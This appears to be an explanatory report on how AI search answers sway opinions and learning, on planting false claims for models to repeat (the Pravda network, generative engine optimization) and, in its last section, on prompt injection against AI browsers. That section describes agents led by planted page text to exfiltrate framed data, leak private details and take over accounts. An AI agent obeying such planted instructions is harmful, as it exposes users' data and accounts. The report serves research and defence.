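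A control group of 396 people saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a box labelled "AI Overview", which contained a summary of about 100 words that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from the same headlines and snippets. The researchers had told the model to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, and they put the box at the top or in the middle of the page. The summaries added no new facts, so anyone who read the whole page carefully could find the same claims without them.

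Participants then rated the food or practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), which the researchers averaged into an attitude score. They also rated how likely they were to consume it and how much they supported a restriction, such as limits on selling raw milk.

| Average score out of 6 | No summary | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|---|
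| Attitude | 3.43 | 3.81 | 3.05 |
| Intention | 3.45 | 3.59 | 3.10 |
| Policy | 2.18 | 2.25 | 1.84 |

The policy scores appear to be reversed, with lower numbers meaning more support for restrictions. Otherwise, the scores would mean that reading about harms made people less willing to restrict the product, which is the opposite of what the researchers report.

Both versions moved attitudes by about 0.4 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who saw the benefit summary would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who saw no summary roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

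Xu, Dash and colleagues conclude that the summaries also changed intentions and policy support, but they based this on an analysis that combined both versions. When the versions were analyzed separately, only the harm summary had a clear effect on either outcome, and the benefit summary's effects were small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two versions could also be due to chance, so these results don't establish that warnings persuade better than praise.

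Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. The harm summary lowered the attitude score by about 0.5 points at the top and 0.26 in the middle. Placement made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. In Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, though, overviews below the top of the page had no measurable effect on clicks. The two studies measured different outcomes. The mock-page participants were also told to browse the page, and spent about a minute and a half on it on average, whereas many real searchers would not have scrolled down to a summary in the middle.

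The experiment shows that one-sided summaries can move opinions, but it had no group with a balanced summary. A summary that gave both sides equal space might not change the average attitude. The result's practical importance depends on how often real overviews favor one side. Aral found that overviews cover a narrower range of content than ordinary results, but this does not establish how often they are one-sided.

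### Why people who trusted AI moved more

The benefit summary changed attitudes and intentions more among people who said they generally trusted AI to give accurate information. Its effect on attitudes was detectable only among those who rated their trust above about 3.4 out of 6. With the harm summary, people with more trust changed their intentions and policy views more, but trust made no clear difference to how much their attitudes changed.

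The simplest explanation is that people give more weight to a source they think is usually right. People who expect AI to be accurate may take the summary as a fair account of the twelve results and read the rest less critically, while those who distrust it may skip the summary or read it as one more claim. But the summaries were one-sided by design, and people could not detect that from their general trust in AI.

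Participants rated their trust in AI after seeing the page, which allows another explanation. A person who already liked raw milk might have given AI a higher rating because they had just read an AI summary praising raw milk. This would produce the same pattern even if trust had no influence on persuasion. Asking about trust before showing the page, or a week earlier, would separate the two explanations.

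People who knew less about a topic also changed their opinions more after reading the benefit summary, though the same caveat about timing applies. This fits older research in which unfamiliar arguments changed more minds than familiar ones. It also suggests that AI answers influence people most when they are searching because they don't yet have a view.

About a fifth of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. Excluding them left the results much the same. Some of them had probably read the summary without noticing its small label, so labelling an answer as AI may do little to help readers discount it.

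### How long do the effects last?

Half of the participants finished the study in under five minutes, so they gave their opinions right after reading. Xu, Dash and colleagues did not ask for those opinions again later. A shift of 0.4 points might last for months, or it might fade the same day if people were repeating what they had just read.

The best recent evidence on duration comes from political persuasion by chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. During the persuasion period, the researchers paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on the study's platform. Someone who earned every payment would have had at least 80 conversations, which is much more exposure than reading one page of search results.

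The result is reassuring, but it may not apply to everyone. The researchers invited 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Those who did were more politically engaged than the average registered voter, and engaged people tend to have firmer views. Opinions about a familiar party or policy are also probably harder to change than opinions about sweeteners. The small effect on voters is therefore compatible with the larger one in the mock-page experiment.

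Other 2026 studies of politics also test conversations instead of search. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage or for allowing immigrants without legal status to pay in-state college tuition. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that reading a short warning beforehand helped people resist a model that tried to change their minds, although a general notice about errors had made no difference to medical students. People may find it easier to resist persuasion they expect than to spot an error they have no reason to suspect.

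A search user has less reason to expect persuasion, because a search engine is presented as a way to look things up. None of these three studies tested what voters learn from AI answers on a results page, so the effect of AI search on elections is still largely unmeasured.

### Asking questions that suit one's own view

On the mock pages, the researchers chose the question and participants could not click on the results. Xu, Dash and colleagues say they have since run a version with clickable results. People searching on their own choose both the question and its wording, and the wording often reveals what they already think. *Selective exposure* is the tendency to seek out information that agrees with one's existing view.

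Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether conversational search makes people seek out more information that agrees with their existing views. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), or student debt relief, and then write a short essay. They randomly assigned each person a conventional search engine, a conversational system built on GPT-4, or the same conversational system with links. All three drew on the same 47 documents on each topic, with 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

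The researchers classified each query by whether it favoured the person's existing view, then subtracted the share of queries that went against that view from the share that agreed with it. A score of zero means an even balance. The average was 1.5% with conventional search and 15.0% with the conversational system, and adding links to the conversational system made little difference (16.2%). People made about three and a half queries each, so a score of 15% means that every two people together made about one more query that agreed with their views than queries that went against them.

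People wrote to the conversational system in longer and more opinionated sentences, which probably explains much of the increase. One participant complained about greedy colleges before asking whether their prices were the real issue. Keywords such as "student loan forgiveness" leave less room to express an opinion.

The query score doesn't measure the bias that people can introduce in conventional search by choosing which articles to open. People using conventional search opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with their views and 3.3 that disagreed. With a conversational system, the model selects what to combine, so people have less need to choose pages and more opportunity to influence what they read through their questions. The experiment therefore shows a difference in how people ask, but not necessarily in how one-sided their reading is overall.

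Opinions did not measurably change in any group, and the essays were equally one-sided across groups. Participants then read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, those who had used conversational search agreed with the article that matched their view 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points more after conventional search. Each group had at most 40 people, so the size of this difference between groups is uncertain.

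In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 more people conversational systems that leaned toward or against their views. They compared these people with the 75 who had already used the neutral systems.

| System | Surplus of agreeing queries | Movement toward own side, six-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Leans toward the user's view | 42.9% | 0.27 |
| Neutral | 15.6% | 0.00 |
| Leans against the user's view | 12.3% | 0.08 |

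The agreeable system nearly tripled the surplus of agreeing queries. Its effect on opinions was borderline and could be due to chance. The system that disagreed with people did not make their questions more balanced, though their essays contained somewhat more opposing arguments. People noticed when a system was biased against their views, but they rated the agreeable system as hardly more biased than the neutral one. A company that relied on complaints to find slanted answers would therefore hear mostly about the ones that annoyed people.

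Google has warned that AI Mode's answers can change depending on how a question is framed. If so, a leading question could get a slanted answer, which could prompt another leading question. In the first experiment, the neutral system interrupted this cycle, which may be why the essays did not differ. The models are now old, and whether today's AI answers interrupt the cycle or reinforce it depends on each product's design.

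### The same facts as a summary or as links

People can learn less from a summary than from reading for themselves, even when the summary is accurate and balanced. The marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants and published the results in October 2025 as *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*.

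In the first experiment described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,104 people to learn about planting a vegetable garden from either Google or ChatGPT. The participants then wrote advice for a friend. This is close to real use, but the two tools might have supplied different information, which could explain a difference in the advice.

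In the second experiment, each of the 1,979 participants typed one query, but all received the same prepared information regardless of what they typed. One group got it as a series of linked websites and the other as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The difference in outcomes persisted, so it cannot have been caused by one tool finding better facts.

To control for the possibility that people treat ChatGPT and Google differently, the third experiment had everyone use Google to learn about leading a healthier life. Some participants used ordinary results and others used an AI Overview. In the fourth experiment, other people rated the advice from the third.

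Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. The advice was shorter and varied less from person to person. Recipients found it less informative and were less likely to adopt it.

Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* explains that the researchers judged how deeply participants had learned from their own reports, from human judges and from software that analysed their texts. The three measures agree, but each is indirect. A person might know a great deal about gardening and write only two lines because the task is dull. People who all read the same text will also tend to write similar advice, even if each understood it perfectly. Asking participants to solve a new problem, such as why tomato leaves had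 turned yellow, would test their learning more directly, particularly a week later.

The participants were also paid a fixed amount regardless of how good their advice was, as Hedrih points out. A ready-made summary lets people paid this way finish quickly. Later experiments found the same pattern on topics that mattered to participants personally, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Samples this large also make small differences easy to detect, so the experiments are better evidence that a loss occurs than that it is large.

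### Does the loss come from the summary or from the saved effort?

Melumad and Yun attribute the loss to the effort a summary saves. Someone who reads several pages has to decide which to open, notice where they conflict, and combine the information. This work makes the material easier to remember and apply. In a news release from New Mexico State University, where he teaches, Yun says AI systems "collapse that effort into a single summary".

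The experiment with identical information supports this account. Participants in both groups typed one query, so the work of searching cannot explain the whole difference. The groups still differed in whether they read one finished text or several separate ones. However, people with the summary also spent less time reading, and the experiments do not show how much of the loss would disappear if they had spent as long as the people with the websites.

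Further studies could usefully compare AI summaries with good articles written by people, such as encyclopaedia entries, which also save readers the work of combining sources. If people learned as little from these articles as from AI summaries, the cause would be ready-made synthesis in general rather than anything particular to language models. If they learned more, the cause might be the brevity or style of AI summaries.

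Adding links to sources did not restore the lost depth. In an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that showed such links, the results were the same as before, and only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants clicked on any. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who was not involved in the study, told Science News Explores that following links or checking facts would provide some of the benefit of web search. That is plausible, and the experiment does not contradict it, because most participants did neither.

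An earlier experiment is consistent with this. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) had 91 university students research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google and then recommend what to do. The students who used ChatGPT put in less mental effort but also researched the topic less deeply.

Research on education is more favourable. *The calculator analogy*, an article on how to use language models well, cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 in which their use tended to go with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. One of the four found smaller and more fragile effects on learners' autonomy. The two sets of results are compatible, because a student with an assignment and a teacher has reasons to work on an answer that a person searching alone may not have. They also suggest the loss is not inevitable. *Responsible use of generative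 AI in Chinese vocational education* describes one alternative, in which students use AI to clarify a problem and find keywords, then use a search engine to check facts and revise their answer.

### When a quick answer is enough

Many searches have no educational purpose. A person who wants to know when to plant tomatoes can get the month from an AI answer and then forget it. Comparing five gardening sites would teach them more, but mostly things they didn't want to know. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, accepts that AI is suitable when someone needs a quick factual answer.

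The experiments also do not measure the value of the time saved. They compare how much people learned about one topic after a shorter session with a summary or a longer one with web pages. Someone who saves ten minutes learning about gardening may spend them reading about something else. To find out whether AI summaries reduce learning overall, researchers would have to give both groups the same total time and let them decide how to use it.

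Depth matters more when people will have to apply what they learn to situations the summary did not cover. A person newly diagnosed with diabetes will make decisions about food for years, and no single answer can cover them all. Depth also matters more for people who have to explain a subject to others or judge conflicting claims about it, as voters do. But people often don't know at the start whether a search will require that depth. Someone who looks up a symptom out of curiosity may later have to make a decision about treatment.

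### From individual readers to public reasoning

These experiments measured individuals, mostly within a single session. Several other conditions would have to hold for the effects to change how a society reasons about contested questions, and the evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Enough people would have to read AI answers on such questions, and this is the best supported condition. Billions of people see AI Overviews, which were rare in the audits for trending political news but common for debate questions and health.

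The answers would also have to lean in a consistent direction. Suppose half of all readers saw the benefit summary from the mock-page experiment and half saw the harm summary. The average attitude would hardly move, because the two effects would nearly cancel. Opinions would spread out slightly, with the standard deviation rising from about 1.55 to 1.60. If everyone saw the same version, the average would move by the full 0.4 points. AI answers could also divide people if each person's answer leaned toward their existing view, as in Sharma's second experiment. There is little evidence on which of these patterns real AI answers follow, and the pattern could differ by topic. Someone who planted material for AI answers to repeat could create a consistent lean.

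The effects would then have to last and accumulate. The eight-week experiment on voters is evidence against this for familiar political views, but no comparable experiment has tested less familiar subjects. The possible loss of depth is just as uncertain in the long term, because language models are too new for studies to have followed their users for many years. People who read summaries daily might become worse at comparing sources through lack of practice, or they might learn when to look further.

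For AI answers to influence people on a mass scale, what one person takes from them would also have to reach others. Melumad and Yun's results partly weaken this concern. If people find advice based on AI summaries less persuasive, it should spread less easily by word of mouth. But the advice was also more uniform, which could matter even if no single piece of it is very persuasive.

Uniformity matters because groups often reason better than their members when people make different mistakes. Suppose *n* people each estimate the cost of a policy. If their errors have variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the group's average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). When ρ is zero, the errors of a thousand people almost cancel out. When ρ is only 0.05, the average of a thousand people is about as accurate as the average of 20 people who err independently. Reading the same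 AI answer could raise ρ by leading people to make the same mistakes.

A shared AI answer could also make each person's estimate more accurate, which lowers σ² and may outweigh the loss from correlated errors. People shared sources long before AI answers, including newspapers, Wikipedia and the first search result, so ρ was never zero. AI answers also change from one search to the next, although two differently worded answers can contain the same mistake. Similar advice about gardening is only weak evidence of correlated errors about public questions, and none of these experiments measured ρ directly.

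Browsing data complicate the idea that AI makes people's reading more uniform. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, studied a nationally representative panel from 2019 to 2024 and records of individual browsing sessions. They found evidence consistent with more individual exploration among people who used language models, and a shift in which parts of the web received attention. The models did not necessarily cause the exploration, because curious people may have been the first to adopt them. Even if the models did, people who each explore more widely can still converge on the same few sites, because they may all be discovering the same pages.

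## Planting false answers by publishing web pages

Some AI answers mislead because someone has published pages for the model to find. In 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain put a page of invented claims about hot dogs on his own website, and within a day Google and ChatGPT were repeating them. Governments and companies have more serious reasons to try the same thing. Planted pages seem to work best on questions that few other pages answer, and much less well on subjects the press has covered thoroughly.

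### The hot-dog champion

Germain's page ranked the technology journalists who were best at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. He describes the result in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini copied his text almost word for word, in its own app and in AI Overviews. ChatGPT also repeated the claims. Anthropic's Claude did not, though it may have been slower to find the page.

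Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo tried the query later, the AI Overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. The companies may have changed something, or news coverage of the hoax may have supplied the models with accurate information. But the improvement was narrow, because Germain had also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping, and when Scientific American's interviewer searched for them after his BBC article appeared, an AI Overview described them as real.

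Germain, a journalist, tested a query that almost nobody makes, so his result does not show how often planted pages succeed. A Business Insider reporter tried to take the title from him by publishing a page about a later contest in Paris, but failed. Germain thinks his claim survived because his BBC article and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC article called it false.

### Why one page was enough

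The hot-dog query was a data void. Germain's page matched it closely, and no other page contradicted his, because people rarely write articles to say that a contest did not happen. Search engines normally use signals such as links from other websites to choose between pages, but these signals make little difference when only one page fits the query. The model then received Germain's text and summarised it faithfully.

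A false page about a well-known subject has to compete with thousands of accurate pages and with what the model learned in training. Google tries not to show AI Overviews for queries that fall into data voids, but it evidently did not recognise this one. Such queries are probably hard to detect automatically, since a single page that closely matches the question can look like a very good result.

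A list of search results would have shown readers that the page ranking Germain first was on Germain's own website. The results below it would have been about other things, suggesting that nobody else had reported the contest. An AI answer removes both clues. It may include a link, but people rarely open it. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) quotes the search consultant Lily Ray, who had tipped Germain off, as calling this a "one true answer" world.

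A list of links does not always protect people, however. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, search engines did worse than chatbots, even though a search counted as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. A written answer can also describe its evidence. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. An AI Overview could have stated that the only source for Germain's title was Germain.

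### The Pravda network

The best-known large-scale attempt to influence AI answers is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites launched in 2022. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year, but they have few readers. One English-language site had about 955 visitors a month. Researchers therefore suspect that the network publishes mainly for search engines and language models. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cited the network's pages, which could help its claims reach models through a more reputable source.

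*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 5% for four chatbots.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
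|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded three ways | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral, asking for yes or no |
| Counted as a failure | Repeats the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirms the claim |
| Answers that failed | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

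The two studies are fairly close on how often Pravda pages appeared as sources. They differ far more on how often chatbots repeated the false claims, probably in large part because the questions were worded differently. According to the full NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database (2025), 150 prompts, a third of the total, came from a "malign actor" who was trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The number of failures was almost the same, at 151.

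NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each wording, so readers cannot tell how many of the failures came from malign prompts, but some certainly did not. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and four answered yes when NewsGuard simply asked whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump.

Timing may also have lowered the second figure. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report came out, and took five of their 13 questions from it. By then companies could have corrected those answers, and chatbots could find NewsGuard's own article.

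The 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard used one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 newer false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and left out malign prompts. Chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, compared with 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong or muddled, many more than the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. The chance of a false answer therefore seems to depend heavily on whether people already assume the story is true when they ask, and perhaps on how new the story is.

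### Which questions brought up Pravda pages

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links mainly to data voids. None of the answers to their three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, linked to the network. All 34 links came from five narrow questions, such as whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, according to the appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

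Whether an answer linked to the Pravda network depended as much on the chatbot as on the question. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, Grok gave six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Those 28 were 27% of all Copilot's answers, and on three of the questions it cited the network all eight times. Only four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim, but ten others presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one described it as a known source of disinformation.

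Data voids explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, and it never cited Pravda. It may have used other websites, repeated something from its training, or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues think guessing is unlikely because several chatbots made mistakes on the same questions. But guessing might explain why Gemini changed its answer between repeats of the same question 17% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots.

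NewsGuard no longer seems to disagree much about data voids. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) uses them to explain several failures. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen and reported that a Russian strike in Ukraine had killed him. Previously, the name had referred online to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Multiple chatbots repeated the story.

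A data void explains why a chatbot uses a planted page, but not why someone published it. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the Pravda network does not target data voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids anyway. The risk is probably greater in languages with fewer reliable news sources online. Sadeghi refers to tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite the Pravda network in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, while Alyukov and colleagues tested only English.

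### Can propaganda get into the model itself?

The American Sunlight Project warned of "LLM grooming", in which propagandists publish so much that models learn their claims during training. Such a claim would be harder to correct than a bad search result because it would be in the model's weights. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of grooming, but their test was not well suited to detecting it. They expected successful grooming to make chatbots link to Pravda sites in answers to many kinds of question. A link shows that a chatbot retrieved a page, but a chatbot could repeat a claim learned in training without linking to anything.

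Waight, Yang and colleagues provide better evidence in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They found 3.1 million documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, making up 1.64% of its Chinese documents. They then further trained Llama 2, an open model, on this kind of material. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

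This shows that state media can influence a model through training, but not that the Pravda network has done so. The researchers trained Llama 2 on a high concentration of the documents, while a commercial model's training data would contain them among billions of others. China also controls much of what its press publishes in Chinese, and no outside network has that kind of control over what is published in English.

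Some developers already take precautions. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper on a new language model, describes removing the Pravda network's sites from the model's training data and cites NewsGuard's one-third figure as part of the reason.

### The trade in being cited

Companies have long paid for search engine optimisation, which means changing a website so that it ranks higher in search results. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the equivalent for AI answers "generative engine optimization". They measured a page's visibility as the share of an answer's words that are in sentences citing it, with more weight for sentences near the beginning. If the sentences citing a page contain 50 of an answer's 200 words, the page's visibility before weighting is 25%.

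The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of the five pages in various ways, and compared the answers. Adding quotations, statistics and references to sources worked well, and the best methods raised visibility by up to 40%, which would be an increase from 25% to 35% in the example above. Much of this is harmless, because a page with good sources is also more useful to human readers. But visibility is a page's share of one answer, so each page gains at the expense of others, and much of the advantage should disappear once competitors do the same.

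Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with live web pages and recent models in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, with the same specifications and almost the same price but different descriptions and reviews. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six. The version with text from the most effective rewriting method ranked first for 66% to 76% of brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

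The researchers had refined this method using ChatGPT's rankings, which may have inflated its score there, but it also did well on Gemini and Grok. However, Claude, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, usually ranked it last or nearly last.

The researchers supplied the pages in both experiments, so neither shows whether optimised text helps a system find a page. The products in the newer test were also equally good on paper, so wording could decide between them, but it might not lift a bad product above a good one.

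Optimisation can also make pages less truthful. Kong and colleagues checked the rewritten descriptions for numbers that the product specifications contradicted or did not support. They found such numbers in all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics, compared with six of the 320 from the other methods. Advice to add statistics is therefore risky when the writer or the rewriting model has no real statistics to use.

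Gizmodo describes a commercial example in which a brand of cannabis gummies got AI to call its products "free from side effects", which is untrue. Searches for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, or the best companies for retirement accounts in gold, returned answers based on the companies' press releases. Germain also mentioned a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product in a category, cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first in about 44% of cases. Someone choosing a clinic may have no opinion yet and little way to judge the answer, so an undisclosed advertisement could do harm.

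### What companies do about it

On 15 May 2026, Google stated that its spam policies also cover AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land (2026) notes that this added no new rules, and Google told reporters it had already been enforcing the existing ones. By late November, Google's policy defined spam to include attempts to manipulate AI responses in Search. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. The policy also bans mass-producing pages to gain rankings and republishing other sites' material without adding anything, which describes the Pravda network well. The policy does not state how often Google enforces these rules against manipulation of AI answers.

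Ranking a site lower works when better pages can go above it. In a data void there may be none, so Google would have to remove the page or withhold the AI answer. In the NPR test, Microsoft's Bing summaries failed to debunk most of the false claims they addressed. After NPR shared the failed queries, those queries no longer produced a summary. But as with the liver-test searches, a differently worded question may still bring up the falsehood.

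Blocking known propaganda sites is also only a partial solution. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian claims from other sites. The network keeps adding new web addresses. NewsGuard sells AI companies current fact-checks and lists of propaganda sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, though this does not make its examples wrong.

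Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users about data voids, pass the same warning to the model, and work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance. Research by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, supports filling the gaps. He told NPR that AI tools make more errors where reliable sources are scarce, and that fact-checks can greatly improve their answers once they are in the training data. This could help with recurring subjects such as biological laboratories, but not with the Jepp Hansen story, because nobody could have written a correction before it existed. For a newly invented story, the warning has to be in the answer itself. For example, the first sentence could state that only Russian state media have reported the pilot's death.

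## AI browsers that read and act on web pages

A false page about a hair clinic can harm people only if they believe it, but an attacker targeting an AI browser may not need to persuade anyone. The model can read pages where the user is logged in, and a browser agent can send messages, fill in forms and buy things there. Text that gets the agent to do the wrong thing can cause a loss even if the user never reads it.

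Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks on the best-known products, but there is little public evidence of attacks on ordinary users. In July 2026, one company's strongest defences stopped every attack in its own browser tests. Other companies have published less. Even a very low failure rate matters because one email can reach a million inboxes.

### The rule that keeps websites apart

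The *same-origin policy* limits when a script, a small program that the browser downloads with a page, can read data from another page. A page's origin is the scheme (such as https), host name and port number in its address. The browser lets a script read another page's data only if all three match or the other site has given permission. Without this policy, any website a person visited could steal messages from an email account open in another tab.

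The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people, so the woman can copy an order number from an email and paste it into the shop's form. A browser agent can do this for her. It reads the email, keeps the text in its record of the session, and types the number into the form. The policy does not stop the transfer, because no script has read the other tab. This is convenient if she asked for it, but text on the shop's page might get the agent to copy something else.

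A prompt injection is a malicious instruction placed in a language model's input. The model receives the user's request and the text of the page as one sequence of tokens. Developers train it to follow the request and treat the page only as material to work on, but it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, distinguishes direct injection, where someone types the instruction into the chat box, from indirect injection, where an attacker puts it in something the agent will read. Indirect injection is the main danger for browser agents. The instruction can be in an email, an image or white text on a white background, so the user may be unable to see it.

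### A data theft in ChatGPT Atlas

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, University of Washington computer scientists Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined how seven products handle that policy. In late January and early February 2026, they tested Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They used their own accounts and test websites, so the experiments put no real user's data at risk.

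One attack on Atlas succeeded in stealing the contents of a page from another site. The attacker's page displayed the other page in a frame, which is a window within a page. Normally neither page can read the other. When the user asked the agent to summarise the attacker's page, text planted there got the agent to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter it in a form, which then submitted automatically to the attacker.

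The theft worked in Atlas's Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for it, so the same kind of theft would be possible in them if a prompt injection succeeded. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not show a complete theft on those three, and their results are therefore evidence of a design weakness but not of how easily someone could exploit it.

The attack also requires that the sensitive site lets other sites display it in a frame and that the user's login works inside that frame. Many banks and email services forbid framing. But a malicious advertisement in a frame can also take data from the sensitive page around it, and a ban on framing that page would not prevent this.

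An ordinary browser enforces the same-origin policy with code that applies the same rule to every request. When an AI agent can see two sites, the separation between them depends on whether the model follows text an attacker has planted on one of them. The model's resistance to this kind of attack, called prompt injection, varies with the wording and can fail by chance.

Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection, largely because their assistants could do less. The most restrictive products give the model limited information about a page in a fixed format. Most of the least restrictive let the agent use the browser much as a person would. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised particular caution with Claude for Chrome, which can insert code into web pages. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work, but other researchers can repeat the tests because the prompts and websites are public.

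Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully to the findings, according to the researchers. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection.

### How often private data reached the wrong site

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such transfers happen. They built imitations of ten kinds of private website, such as banks and pharmacies, and five kinds of website where a leak would be serious, such as Reddit and Google Forms. An agent first did a task on a private site that involved invented personal data. It then did a harmless task on a second site, where the researchers had planted an instruction to reveal the data. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the instruction asked for.

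The researchers ran each of the 50 pairings three times on Comet and Atlas. The published results add up to leaks in about 60% to 67% of runs, depending on the product and model. On the imitation Google Forms, nearly every run leaked, perhaps because typing information into a form was already part of the agent's task. These rates apply only when an agent encounters a planted instruction, which probably happens rarely in everyday use.

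Data can also leak without an attacker. In the open-source browser BrowserOS, the researchers displayed a private page in a frame on another site and asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. The summary included private data every time. The agent leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other with no planted text.

### Demonstrations by Brave and Zenity

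The browser company Brave found that Perplexity's browser, Comet, gave its model part of a web page without separating the text from the user's instructions (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*). Brave reported this to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity changed Comet two days later, but the fix was incomplete. A patch that seemed to work on 13 August also proved incomplete, according to a timeline by ToolsLib.

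In October Brave published two more cases. Comet could pick up instructions from text in screenshots that people could barely see. Another browser, Fellou, could pick up instructions from a malicious page when a user only asked the assistant to open it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib called prompt injection "a systemic challenge" for AI browsers. Brave competes with these products and was planning its own agent, but by then the same weakness had appeared in browsers from several companies.

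The security company Zenity went further at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2026. It demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes them as "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to click on anything malicious. In several cases the victim did ask the agent for something ordinary:

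| Product | What the agent met | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email, when asked to summarise the inbox | Copied emails, shared files and took over accounts |
| Comet | A calendar invitation, when asked to accept it | Read local files and took over a password manager |
| Atlas | A link under a social media post | Sent fraudulent messages to the victim's contacts |

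On Comet, Gemini and Edge, Zenity also reached developer tools on the user's computer. Most people don't have such tools installed, so these attacks mainly affect programmers.

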